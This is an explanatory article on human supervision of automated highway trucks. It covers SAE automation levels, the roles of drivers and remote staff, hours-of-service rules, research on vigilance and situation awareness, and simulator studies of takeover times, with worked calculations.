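# Human supervision of automated trucks on highways: takeover performance, remote support and cost

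## Levels of automation and the people who support an automated truck

An automated truck is a goods vehicle in which computers and sensors do some or all of the driving. Many developers focus on long highway trips between freight terminals. People still support these trucks, and their work varies greatly with the design. A person may sit behind the wheel with only seconds to act, or may work at a desk in another city with no control over the brakes.

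Suppose a fully loaded automated truck travelling at 65 miles per hour comes upon a crash that no map or traffic service has reported yet. Wreckage blocks the right-hand lane, and a police officer is waving vehicles past on the left. Who has to act, and how soon, depends on the level of automation. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known in the industry as J3016, sets out the usual scale. SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers, prepared it with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The scale runs from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5, where a system can drive wherever a person reasonably could. The levels that matter for highway trucks are 2, 3 and 4.

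At Level 2 (partial automation), the system steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times. The system recognizes only some road situations and may miss a wreck with a police officer beside it. The driver must see the scene and brake or change lanes at once, even if no alarm sounds.

At Level 3 (conditional automation) the system drives and also monitors the road, so the person in the driver's seat may look away. In one of SAE International's examples, a system driving in a freeway traffic jam cannot deal with a crash scene and alerts the person, who takes over and steers around it. The system keeps driving for "at least several seconds" after the alert; SAE International sets no exact figure and expects the designer to allow enough time. While the system drives, the person need not supervise it but must remain receptive, as someone can notice a ringing telephone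 without listening for it. The person must also be receptive to obvious failures of the truck itself, so if a front tire bursts, the person should feel the truck pull to one side and take over, even if the system has given no alert.

At Level 4 (high automation), the system drives within set conditions and brings the vehicle to a safe stop without human help. It may get past the wreck unaided. If it cannot, it stops, and a person elsewhere may look through its cameras and suggest a way around. Nobody has to act within seconds. Aurora, a developer of driverless trucks, described such an arrangement to a US senator in February 2026. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) gives an "unusual road closure" as an example of when a truck might need remote advice, and writes that a truck whose request goes unanswered would carry out a safe maneuver, such as pulling off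 the freeway. This is the company's account of its own design requirement and includes no test results.

Level 4 differs from Level 3 in guaranteeing a safe stop. Some Level 3 systems can pull onto an empty shoulder, but SAE International keeps them at Level 3 because they have no alternative where the road has no shoulder. If the person at Level 3 never responds, the vehicle may, as a last resort, brake to a halt in its lane with the hazard lamps on. SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) reports that the main changes in the 2021 edition of the levels included clearer wording on the boundary between Levels 3 and 4 and new terms for remote support.

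### Terms for driving, stopping and taking over

The driving task is the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking, accelerating and watching the road. SAE International calls it the "dynamic driving task", and its full definition also includes planning maneuvers and signaling to other road users. The task does not include choosing the destination, route or departure time, so a dispatcher who sends out a truck is not driving it.

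A system's operating conditions, which the standards call its operational design domain, are the roads, weather, speeds and times for which the developer designs it. One of SAE International's examples is a truck that carries parts from a seaport to a distribution center 30 miles away, only in daytime and on prescribed roads. Every Level 4 system has limits of this kind. A freight company can learn little from the label "Level 4" unless the developer also states the conditions, because a system that qualifies on one dry stretch of Texas interstate may have to stop in snow.

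A safe stop (a "minimal risk condition" in the standards) is a stable stopped state that the system reaches when it cannot continue. A stop can meet this definition without being safe in the everyday sense. SAE International describes it as reducing the risk of a crash, and accepts a stop within the current travel path as well as one on the shoulder, depending on what has failed and where. A heavy truck standing in a live highway lane can therefore qualify. Some rare failures, such as the loss of both main and backup power, disable the automated system altogether. The vehicle may then halt where it is, but SAE International does not count this as a safe stop achieved by the system.

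At Level 3, a takeover request is the system's signal for the driver to resume driving. Takeover time runs from that signal to the driver's first deliberate steering or pedal input. The time budget runs from the same signal to the moment the truck reaches the hazard or the system's limit. If the budget is shorter than the takeover time, the truck reaches that point before the driver responds.

Published takeover times are not always comparable, because researchers stop timing at different points. The ISO vocabulary on the subject, ISO 21959:2020, measures up to the start of manual driving. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) explains that some studies take this to mean hands back on the wheel, while others wait for a conscious input, usually a steering-wheel angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal more than 10 percent down. Liang and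 colleagues use the conscious input because they consider the return of the hands closer to a reflex, which changes little from one situation to another. Neither measure includes the rest of the manoeuvre, such as getting the truck past a wreck.

Liang and colleagues cite an analysis of 520 takeover cases in which the mean takeover time varied from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72 seconds. A truck at 65 miles per hour covers about 95 feet each second, so before the driver's first input it would travel about 260 feet at the average time and more than a third of a mile at the longest. In the same analysis, a time budget of 8 seconds or less counts as high urgency and one of 15 seconds or more as low.

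The manufacturer assigns a system's level, based on what the designers intend the person and the system each to do. No test or set of tests can conclusively establish it. A Level 4 truck on trial remains Level 4 even while a test driver supervises every mile, and a Level 3 driver who has fallen asleep still has the duty to take over. The level does not show whether a particular truck reliably reaches a safe stop, which only evidence from tests and operation can establish.

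### The people in the cab, at the desk and on the roadside

The table sets out six human roles. "Driver", "remote assistant" and "remote driver" follow SAE International. The other three are trade terms, two of which have near equivalents in SAE International's terminology. SAE International calls a safety driver a test driver, and an observer fits its definition of a passenger, a person in the vehicle who has no role in operating it.

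| Role | Can the person control the truck? | How quickly must they respond? | Does every truck need one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Yes, from the cab | At Level 2, at once and without an alert; at Level 3, within the time budget | Yes at Levels 2 and 3; at Level 4, only for parts of a trip outside the operating conditions |
| Safety driver | Yes, from the cab | At once, whenever the system errs | Yes, during supervised testing |
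| Observer | No part in driving | No driving response | Not for driving, though a company or a rule may still put one in each cab |
| Remote assistant | No; gives information or advice | No safety deadline at Level 4; a slow answer delays the freight | No; one person can serve several trucks |
| Remote driver | Yes, over a data link | As fast as a driver in the cab | One for each truck during remote driving, or while it relies on a remote person to take over |
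| Roadside technician | Only at the stopped truck, and only if qualified to drive it | After the safe stop; travel time sets the pace | No; one person can cover many trucks |

An observer and a safety driver can look the same from outside the truck, since both may sit in the front of the cab. However, a test truck may crash if its safety driver fails to intervene, whereas a driverless truck is designed to need no intervention from its observer. Aurora carried observers in its driverless trucks for a time and has since begun to run trucks without them.

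Remote assistance and remote driving differ in who does the driving. In one of SAE International's examples, a vehicle stops for an object that appears too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the system that it may proceed. The system still does all the steering and braking, but it relies on the assistant's judgment that the object is harmless, so poor advice could lead it to proceed when it shouldn't. Interiano addresses this concern for Aurora, stating that its system acts on a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so, and that its assistants cannot drive the truck remotely.

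A remote driver steers and brakes in real time, so the vehicle's safety depends partly on the quality of the data link. SAE International gives the example of a remote driver returning a delivery vehicle to its yard after the vehicle has parked itself because of a fault. The 2021 edition also allows for a Level 3 vehicle with an empty cab, provided that a remote person can receive takeover requests, notice evident failures such as a burst tire, and start driving over the link almost immediately. A truck with an empty cab is therefore Level 3, not Level 4, if it depends even occasionally on a remote person to take over the driving task.

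The standards give less attention to technicians. SAE International lists repair and the response to breakdowns among the functions of running a fleet, and describes a Level 4 vehicle that pulls over, switches on its hazard lamps and calls for roadside assistance. Even if its automation works without error, a driverless truck needs another arrangement for work that someone aboard a conventional truck can do, such as inspecting a tire or putting out warning triangles.

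### Hours-of-service limits

In the United States, the hours a truck can run have long depended on the hours its driver can work. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates interstate trucking, limits how long drivers may work before they rest. According to FMCSA's *Summary of Hours of Service Regulations*, after 10 consecutive hours off duty, a driver carrying freight may drive for at most 11 hours, and only within 14 consecutive hours of coming on duty. Stopping for lunch or waiting at a loading dock does not normally extend the 14 hours. The driver must also take a 30-minute break from driving after 8 hours of driving, and may not drive after 60 hours on duty in 7 days, or 70 hours in 8. Drivers with a sleeper berth may split the 10 hours of rest, for instance into 7 hours in the berth and 3 hours off duty at another time.

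A 1,000-mile trip at an average of 60 miles per hour takes a little under 17 hours of driving. A lone driver covers 660 miles, rests for 10 hours and then finishes, so the trip takes just over 27 hours, including the half-hour break. A truck that needs nobody aboard could do it in about 17 hours plus fuel stops and inspections. Two drivers taking turns come close to that time but add a second wage.

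A person who stays at the wheel of an automated truck is still subject to the limits on driving hours, though automation may make those hours easier. The regulation counts all time at the driving controls of a truck in operation as driving time, and FMCSA's *Hours of Service Definitions* (2020) applies this even to a driver stuck on an impassable highway. On that wording, a Level 2 or Level 3 driver uses up the 11 hours of permitted driving even while the system steers, and so does a safety driver.

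FMCSA classes a co-driver who rides in the passenger seat as on duty but not driving. The definition reprinted by J. J. Keller, a publisher of compliance guides, counts nearly all time aboard a commercial vehicle as on-duty time, except rest in a parked vehicle or a sleeper berth and up to 3 hours in the passenger seat. Under the official text in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), those 3 hours can count towards rest only in combination with at least 7 consecutive hours in the berth. The limits forbid driving after too many hours but do not forbid riding, so they affect an observer less directly than a driver. However, an observer who may have to drive during the trip must have hours left to do so, and even one who never drives needs to sleep.

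A truck with nobody aboard has no driver whose hours could run out. As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2025, the *AMERICA DRIVES Act* would require the Secretary of Transportation to make this explicit for trucks that run with the automated system engaged and no human driver on board. The legal duties of remote staff are a separate matter. FMCSA is considering more flexibility for conventional drivers. The Trucker's *Rethinking the clock* describes two pilot programs that the agency outlined in October 2026, one letting participants pause the 14-hour window for up to 3 hours and the other letting them split their rest into two periods of 5 hours. According to Land Line's *Truckers to FMCSA*, public comment on both remains open until December 7. Most drivers remain under the existing rules.

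### A hub-to-hub trip

In hub-to-hub operation, the automated system drives only the highway part of a trip, and people drive the streets at either end. A local driver takes a loaded trailer from a warehouse to a terminal near the interstate. Staff there couple it to an automated truck, check the tires, brakes and sensors, and engage the system. The truck drives perhaps several hundred miles on the highway and exits close to a second terminal, where another local driver collects the trailer for delivery. On the way, a remote assistant may send the truck guidance about a closed lane, and a technician may drive out to it if a tire fails. In another version, one driver stays aboard for the whole trip and drives the streets at both ends. SAE International regards that person as a passenger while a Level 4 system is driving. If the passenger is asleep when the freeway section ends, the system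 has to stop safely by itself.

For the same trailer and route, the two versions differ in the paid staff they require and the number of hours the truck runs. A freight company choosing between them needs to know which of the six roles its trucks require, what evidence supports that answer, and how much each role adds to the cost per mile.

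## Why automation falls back on people, and why people monitor poorly

A company may keep a person available to prevent a crash when an automated truck's system fails, to resume a trip after a safe stop, or to do physical and legal tasks that the system cannot. Only crash prevention requires a response within seconds. If the system steers towards a stopped car and a person is the only safeguard, that person has to brake or steer before the truck reaches the car. People restart, repair and inspect a truck while it is stopped, and if it is on a shoulder or in a yard, a slow response mainly delays the load.

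The research on poor monitoring is about preventing crashes. It applies most directly to Level 2 drivers and safety drivers, who must notice an error for themselves, and less directly to Level 3 drivers.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why automation leaves people with the hardest moments. It deals mainly with industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft. A designer who considers operators unreliable automates as much as possible, leaving them "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". In practice, the operator watches the system and takes over when something goes wrong.

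Bainbridge argues that this arrangement weakens the skills it relies on. Manual skill deteriorates without use, especially the sense of how far to move a control and when. An operator who has only been watching may overcorrect, and then cannot easily tell whether the equipment or their own inputs are causing the trouble. A truck driver who takes over as a tire bursts could be similarly unsure why the trailer is swaying. People usually take over because something is already wrong, so they need more than average skill at that moment.

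Operators also need time to understand the current situation. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must act at once has only minimal information. She adds that the first people to monitor an automated plant learned their skills by running it manually, which later generations will not have done. Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need intervention, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

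The paper is an argument from industrial experience and contains no experiment on drivers. A highway is easier to take in at a glance than a chemical plant. A truck driver who still drives the streets at both ends of a trip gets regular practice, but little of it is in recovering a truck from a fault at 65 miles per hour.

### Attention during a long watch

Bainbridge's claim about watching rests on the work of Norman Mackworth, who began laboratory studies of vigilance in the 1940s. In his best-known test, people watched a clocklike dial for the occasional double step of its pointer. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of such research, reports that Mackworth found a robust decline in detection after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay attention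 had no effect. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) places most of the decline earlier, in the first 15 minutes, after which performance levels off.

Researchers disagree about why observers detect fewer signals as a watch goes on. Many use signal detection theory, in which detections fall if sensitivity drops or the criterion rises. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the evidence produced by real signals and by background noise, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is the amount of evidence an observer requires before responding. Klein and Feltmate report that the criterion often rises during a watch, whereas an apparent loss of sensitivity can be a statistical artifact when observers make almost no false alarms. Observers may also look away or daydream for a while.

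The criterion may rise because people at first expect more signals than come, and respond less as they learn the true rate. Klein and Feltmate cite an analysis of 30 published studies that supports this explanation. If this also holds for trucks, even a conscientious supervisor would wait longer before treating a slight drift towards the next lane as an error, because the truck corrected earlier drifts on its own.

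Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, tested for the same decline by having participants watch for road hazards during a 40-minute drive in a simulated automated vehicle. Their detection rate fell steeply and their reactions slowed. Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018) puts the fall at 30 percent from the start of the drive to the end. In Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019), an account of a follow-up study, Greenlee again says that drivers fail to stay alert and that the problem worsens over time.

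Greenlee and his co-authors also found that participants rated the monitoring as demanding and stressful. McWilliams and Ward describe studies in which drivers reported less workload after partially automated driving than after manual driving. They attribute lapses to underload, in which too little demand leads to fatigue or mind-wandering. The results may differ because Greenlee's participants had to search for hazards throughout. Neither result suggests that low workload keeps a supervisor alert for an emergency.

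*Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a 2025 review, describes Hancock's argument that the decline in vigilance is largely a product of the laboratory, where an experimenter imposes an artificial monitoring task. In response, the review cites studies of automated driving in which people detected fewer critical events as time passed. These studies only partly answer the objection. An experimenter also imposes the task in a simulator, so observation on public roads is a better test.

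### Losing awareness outside the control loop

A driver can be awake and looking ahead and still have a poor grasp of the traffic. Human-factors researchers call this grasp situation awareness. It consists of perceiving what is nearby, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. Endsley (2018), in *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, describes operators who lose it as "out of the loop". They are slow to detect a problem, then slow to work out what the automation is doing and take over.

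Endsley attributes the loss to weaker monitoring, changes in the feedback people receive, and a shift from active to passive processing. A driver who is about to change lanes has to check which vehicles are behind and how fast they are closing. Someone watching the system make the same lane change can skip those checks, and so may not know that a motorcycle is alongside when the system fails. The supervisor also has to track the automation itself, including whether it is engaged and whether it has recognized a hazard.

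At Level 3, a takeover request means the driver doesn't have to detect the problem, but they still have to rebuild their picture of the scene. The time budget must therefore allow for this as well as for reaching for the wheel.

It is unclear how well such models predict performance in real work. Jamieson and Skraaning, responding to comments by Kaber, agree with him that models of automation built on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They want research to move from constrained artificial tasks towards real operating environments. Endsley's account gives good reason to expect slower recovery, but it cannot predict how many seconds a particular truck driver will lose.

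### Trust in a system that rarely fails

A driver who has seen a system handle every lane closure for a month can reasonably check it less often at the next one. This trust can still be dangerous, because the driver has encountered few of the situations in which the system would fail.

Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, followed this process over five 25-minute drives in a city simulator, a day or two apart. The simulated car had Level 2 automation, which for 22 of the drivers worked without fault until near the end of the fifth drive. These drivers trusted it more before the fourth and fifth drives than before the first. Then the car failed, without warning, to slow for a 10 km/h sign and a construction barrier. At 30 km/h, drivers had 5.79 seconds between the sign and a collision. Nineteen of the 22 intervened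 only after passing the sign, eight of those came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, and two of the 22 hit the barrier.

In each drive, the car asked a second group of 23 to take over at five system limits. They reacted faster to the silent failure than the first group did. Four of them came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, including one who crashed. Nkusi and colleagues conclude that encountering limits keeps drivers from trusting the system too much. The groups took part months apart, and the second already reported lower trust before its first drive, which weakens the comparison. No one faced the silent failure on a first drive, so the experiment cannot show how much of the slow response came from repeated use.

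One failure may not correct overtrust for long. In a Level 3 simulator study, *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), trust fell immediately after a failure and then fully recovered. Participants also monitored more and took over more often when the simulated drive was riskier. This suggests that drivers adjust to dangers they can see, but a silent fault on a clear road gives them no cue to do so.

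### One event in 10,000 miles

Suppose a supervised truck needs human help without warning once every 10,000 miles on average. At a steady 65 miles per hour, that is about once every 154 hours, or once every 14 full shifts at the 11-hour driving limit. If these events come at random, a given shift has about a 7 percent chance of containing one, and a given half hour has about a 1 in 300 chance. One gap in 20 between events would be longer than 30,000 miles, or about 42 full shifts.

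By the time help is needed, the driver has typically watched for weeks without having to intervene. The driver has had no recent practice handling a failure, may be only partly aware of the traffic, and has good reason to expect the next minute to be uneventful. A less capable system requires its driver to act more often. McWilliams and Ward cite an on-road analysis of a partially automated vehicle that required driver interaction every 150 to 250 miles, or every two to four hours at 65 miles per hour.

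Laboratory studies do not reproduce such long gaps. The vigilance curves that Klein and Feltmate reprint come from tests with about 30 signals an hour, a rate that would give about 4,600 signals in 154 hours. The curves support the expectation that readiness falls, but they do not measure how ready a person is for a single event after three weeks without one.

### Why a better system can be harder to supervise and still safer

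In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Endsley calls this problem the "automation conundrum": as a system becomes more reliable, the people overseeing it become less aware of the situation and less likely to take over successfully. This does not mean that more reliable systems crash more often.

Let *r* be the number of failures per mile that need a person, and *m* the share of them that the person misses. If every miss ends in a crash, misses cause *r* × *m* crashes per mile. The miss rates below are invented to show how *r* and *m* interact.

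| Miles between failures | Share missed | Miles between resulting crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5% | 200,000 |
| 20,000 | 15% | 133,000 |
| 100,000 | 30% | 333,000 |

Doubling the distance between failures makes the truck less safe in this example, because the driver becomes three times as likely to miss one. A tenfold increase makes it safer, even though the driver is six times as likely to miss a failure. Once failures are more than 200,000 miles apart, the truck is safer than in the first row even if nobody is watching. These comparisons assume that failures stay equally severe. If engineers fix the mild ones first, those that remain may be harder to survive.

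Endsley's 2018 presentation gives a 2015 federal figure of one crash per 491,641 miles for human drivers, which is not specific to trucks. To match that rate with a system that fails once every 10,000 miles, the supervisor could miss no more than about 2 percent of failures. If the system failed once every 100,000 miles, the supervisor could miss about 20 percent. The calculation leaves out crashes that a human driver would have had but the automation prevents.

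### Driver monitoring and shared control

One way to address poor monitoring is to monitor the supervisor. Nkusi and colleagues equipped their simulator with gaze tracking that followed United Nations rules and the protocol of Euro NCAP, a European car-safety program. The system warned drivers who looked away from the road for more than 5 seconds at a time, or for a total of 10 seconds within any 30. It was running for every participant, including during the late responses and all three collisions. The experiment therefore does not show how drivers would have done without it, but it does show that watching the road as the rules require is not enough to ensure a timely, safe response. Bainbridge saw a similar weakness in requiring plant operators to keep a written log, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

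Another approach, shared control, leaves the driver part of the work. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) examined intermediate divisions of a control task between person and computer, which researchers had proposed as a way to keep operators involved. Bainbridge suggests a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical. She advises against staging extra failures to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting the system. These measures can make a supervisor more effective, but the truck still needs that person at the wheel, who must be paid and is subject to hours-of-service limits.

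### What a truck without a human fallback must prove

Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where a process can shut down simply and cheaply. For failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning, she calls for a reliable automatic response rather than human intervention, whatever it costs. If such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says that nobody should build the process. A highway truck falls between her examples because it can stop, unlike an aircraft in flight, but stopping in the wrong place creates a new hazard.

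A Level 4 developer therefore has to show that the truck detects its own failures, including those of its sensors and computers. Bainbridge warns that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it. For instance, a system that steers against the pull of a tire that is losing air may hide the problem until it can no longer hold the lane. The truck also needs to recognize when it has left its operating conditions, such as when rain turns to snow.

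Detecting a fault is of little use unless the truck can still brake and steer. A truck that slows from 65 miles per hour by 4.5 miles per hour each second needs about 14 seconds and 690 feet to stop, and longer if it must first cross a lane. Braking, steering, computing and power must all keep working for that long after the fault. Duplicate parts help only if one event cannot disable both, so two steering motors on a single power supply are not fully redundant.

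The truck also needs a safe place to stop. This may be simple on a road with a wide, clear shoulder, but on a bridge or in a work zone the nearest suitable place may be a mile ahead. A fault that allows only a few more seconds of driving would then leave the truck in a live lane. The developer can exclude such stretches from the operating conditions, or show that the truck can keep driving long enough after a fault to clear them.

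Proving all this through mileage alone is slow. Human drivers had one fatal crash per 95 million miles in 2015, according to Endsley's presentation. A fleet would have to drive about 285 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate was lower. Engineers can learn faster by cutting power or disabling a sensor on a test track, but only about faults they have thought of. Bainbridge pointed out that simulator training for operators has the same limit, because nobody can simulate an unknown fault.

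## Simulator experiments: how fast and how well drivers take back control

The designer of a Level 3 system has to decide how long before a hazard the system should alert the driver to take over. Researchers have mostly used driving simulators to study how much time drivers need, because exposing volunteers to real hazards on a highway would be unsafe. The simulated vehicle is usually a car, so applying the distances and forces to a loaded truck requires care.

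### A takeover experiment, step by step

In *Take over!*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment whose 7-second time budget many later researchers adopted. They tested 32 BMW employees in a simulator with a moving base and a 180-degree view. Participants first practiced driving manually, switching the automation on and off, and recognizing the takeover request. In the test drive, the car drove itself along a three-lane freeway at up to 120 km/h (75 mph). The researchers told participants that the system was flawless and that they did not need to monitor it unless it asked them to take over.

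Participants did a visual search task meant to draw their attention away from the road, for 30 seconds at a time with a minute's break in between. Half did the task on a handheld tablet and half on a display in the center console. After about 14 minutes on average, the car ahead swerved into the middle lane, revealing a crash in the right-hand lane. At the same time, a tone sounded and an icon lit up on the dashboard. Half the participants were then 5 seconds from the crash, and the other half 7 seconds. They could stop in their lane or move to the middle lane, which was empty, but they had to check this themselves.

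An eye tracker recorded when each participant looked away from the task, looked at the road and checked the left mirror. Other sensors recorded when the driver touched the wheel, signaled, steered or braked. The study used the forces on the car and its path after the request to measure how well the driver handled the takeover. A comparison group of 17 drove the same road manually and came upon the same crash without a warning sound.

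Later experiments changed parts of this design. In *Highly automated driving*, for example, participants could read a text on a side screen and had 8 seconds to respond with a pedal, the steering wheel or a button.

### Takeover times in 129 studies

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The 2.72-second average takeover time and the wide range around it come from this analysis. It used 520 values, each the average for a group of drivers under one set of conditions. These averages have a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, and individual drivers vary more widely.

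The shortest and longest takeover times come from very different tasks. In one study, participants braked for a conspicuous red stop sign and took 0.87 seconds on average. In another, drivers had a 60-second countdown to the takeover and took 19.8 seconds. An overall mean across such studies depends heavily on which experiments researchers chose to run.

The effects of particular conditions are more informative. Zhang and colleagues first compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, which keeps the other conditions constant. The table shows the average differences, with an asterisk where a comparison is based on five or fewer studies.

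| Change in conditions | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert with no other task* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 s |
| Visual task with the hands free instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Request that the driver can anticipate* | −0.54 s |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
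| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone* | −1.41 s |

They also fitted a statistical model to all 520 averages, which predicts the natural logarithm of the mean takeover time, T. Take a Level 3 driver who is looking at a mounted screen when an audible request arrives, 8 seconds or less before a collision and with no other traffic to consider. The terms below are, in order, the constant and the effects of Level 3 automation, an audible request, a visual task and high urgency:

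ln T = 1.062 + 0.285 − 0.213 + 0.098 − 0.466 = 0.766, so T = 2.15 seconds.

Because the scale is logarithmic, further effects multiply the takeover time. Holding the device in the hand multiplies it by 1.26 and having to allow for other traffic by 1.20, which together raise the estimate from 2.15 seconds to about 3.25. A non-urgent situation alone raises it from 2.15 seconds to 3.43.

Zhang and colleagues explain the effect of urgency by separating drivers' ability to act quickly from their motivation to do so. A driver with time to spare may check the mirrors and adjust the seat before touching the controls. Takeover time therefore depends on the situation as well as the driver, and Zhang and colleagues advise against treating a low average as a design target in itself. They recommend keeping handheld devices away from drivers who might face an urgent request. Moving the hands from a device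 to the wheel can take longer than perceiving and understanding the request.

Age had no clear effect on takeover time in the direct comparisons or the model, even though several studies compared people in their twenties with people around 70. This may be because older drivers are more cautious and take over promptly even when they could wait.

### Takeovers without urgency

Some takeovers are routine, such as when a Level 3 truck nears the exit for its terminal. The need for the driver to resume control is predictable minutes ahead, and nothing is blocking the road.

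Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, had 26 people either read a newspaper or monitor the system until it asked them to take over. The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars* reports that requests came at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds in normal motorway conditions. Drivers who were reading responded more slowly, and their response times varied more. According to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Over to You, Automation* (2017), the simulated speed was 70 mph and response times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

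*Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, puts the median difference between relaxed and urgent takeovers at 2.1 to 3.5 seconds, depending on how engaged drivers were in another task. A driver who took 25 seconds with an empty road ahead might have acted much sooner in front of a wreck, but the experiment did not include one, so it cannot show how much sooner.

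For routine handovers, the system should alert drivers early. The Engineer reports that the researchers warned against using emergency experiments to set the lead time for such handovers. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) adds that designers should consider the whole range of takeover times as well as the average. The procedure in *Model-based estimation of the state of vehicle automation* gave drivers 45 seconds to take over at the planned end of the automated road section, but only 8 seconds after an unexpected event such as the loss of sensors.

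### Practice, expectation and the absence of danger

Participants in these experiments have good reason to expect a takeover request, whereas a truck driver whose system rarely needs help may go weeks without one. Eriksson and Stanton's drivers received requests less than a minute apart. In *The Effects of Landmark Salience on Drivers’ Spatial Cognition and Takeover Performance*, participants had the takeover procedure thoroughly explained to them and then went through it eight times in one session.

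In the meta-analysis, drivers were one second faster on their second takeover than on their first, and 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under more than one condition. Zhang and colleagues therefore urge caution with times from repeated trials. Drivers who get their first request after weeks of uneventful driving may take more than a second longer than the published averages, since even a participant's first trial usually comes soon after a briefing.

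Gold and colleagues avoided most of the practice effect by giving each participant only one test takeover. Participants had still rehearsed the signal that day and had been riding in automated mode for about 15 minutes. Many of the papers Zhang and colleagues collected do not report how long the automated drive lasted or how drowsy the driver was, so the model omits both. Fatigue and sleep matter more for a truck driver on a long night shift than for a volunteer on a short drive.

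The lack of physical danger could have the opposite effect. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who feel safe in a simulator may see less reason to hurry. The 2026 review by Liang and colleagues gives this some indirect support. It includes 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, which took an average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in the meta-analysis. The drivers, vehicles and events may also have differed, so the gap does not measure the effect of the simulator alone.

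In Zhang and colleagues' model, takeover times did not differ significantly between more and less realistic simulators. That offers some reassurance about results from cheaper equipment, but drivers face no risk of injury in any simulator and may react differently on the road. The direction of an effect, such as the delay from holding a phone, is more likely to carry over to the road than its exact size.

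### From seconds to distance

The table converts these times to distances for a truck traveling at a steady 65 miles per hour (29 meters per second). It includes the 10 seconds that Mercedes-Benz allows drivers on the road, as reported in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025).

| Time | Example | Distance at 65 mph |
|---|---|---|
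| 2.7 s | Average takeover time in the meta-analysis | 78 m (260 ft) |
| 5 s | Shorter time budget in Gold and colleagues' experiment | 145 m (480 ft) |
| 7 s | Common time budget in experiments | 203 m (670 ft) |
| 10 s | Time that Mercedes-Benz allows | 290 m (950 ft) |
| 25.7 s | Slowest response in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment | 750 m (2,450 ft) |

With a 7-second budget, a driver who takes back control in the average time of 2.7 seconds has more than 4 seconds left to brake or change lanes. The average isn't enough to judge whether the budget is safe, because collisions depend on the slowest responses and takeover times are skewed, with a few drivers taking far longer than most.

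An example from the review by Liang and colleagues shows how much this matters. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues (2016) with a 7-second budget, young drivers in dense traffic took 3.52 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.17. Suppose that individual times follow a log-normal distribution, a common choice for skewed data. Its two parameters are then:

σ² = ln(1 + (1.17 / 3.52)²) = 0.105

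μ = ln 3.52 − σ² / 2 = 1.206

Half the drivers would respond within 3.3 seconds, but about 11 percent would need more than 5 seconds and about 1 percent more than 7. If a fleet drove 10 million miles a year and needed help once every 10,000 miles, it would send 1,000 requests a year. In about 11 of them, the truck would reach the hazard before the driver responded. In about 95 more, the driver would respond with less than 2 seconds left.

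A vehicle traveling at 65 miles per hour covers 58 meters in two seconds. Stopping within that distance takes a deceleration of 7.3 meters per second squared, more than three times the 2.0 meters per second squared of a controlled stop. The driver would almost certainly have to swerve instead, which would be safe only if the next lane were empty.

These numbers depend on the assumed shape of the distribution, and real drivers may react faster as the hazard gets closer. The published averages also understate how slow the slowest drivers are, because they leave out anyone who never reacts before the collision and so has no takeover time. Zhang and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean takeover time and its standard deviation, so conditions that slow the average driver also tend to make drivers' times vary more.

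A sample of 20 or 30 alert volunteers cannot show how a driver asleep at the wheel would respond, so Zhang and colleagues say that their analysis cannot support estimates of crash risk or a general rule for a safe time budget.

### Why a fast takeover can be a bad one

In Gold and colleagues' experiment, drivers with less time reacted sooner. Those with 5 seconds to take over first braked after 2.06 seconds on average and first steered after 2.27 seconds. For those with 7 seconds, the averages were 3.10 and 3.65 seconds. The 5-second group did better if judged only by takeover time.

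Drivers with less time to take over generally drove worse. More of them braked, which Gold and colleagues interpret as a way to buy time when a driver cannot yet decide what to do. Three made unnecessary full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder, although the middle lane was free. They also checked their mirrors and blind spots less. Only a minority in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The researchers had not put a car in the blind spot, so these missed checks could not lead to a collision there.

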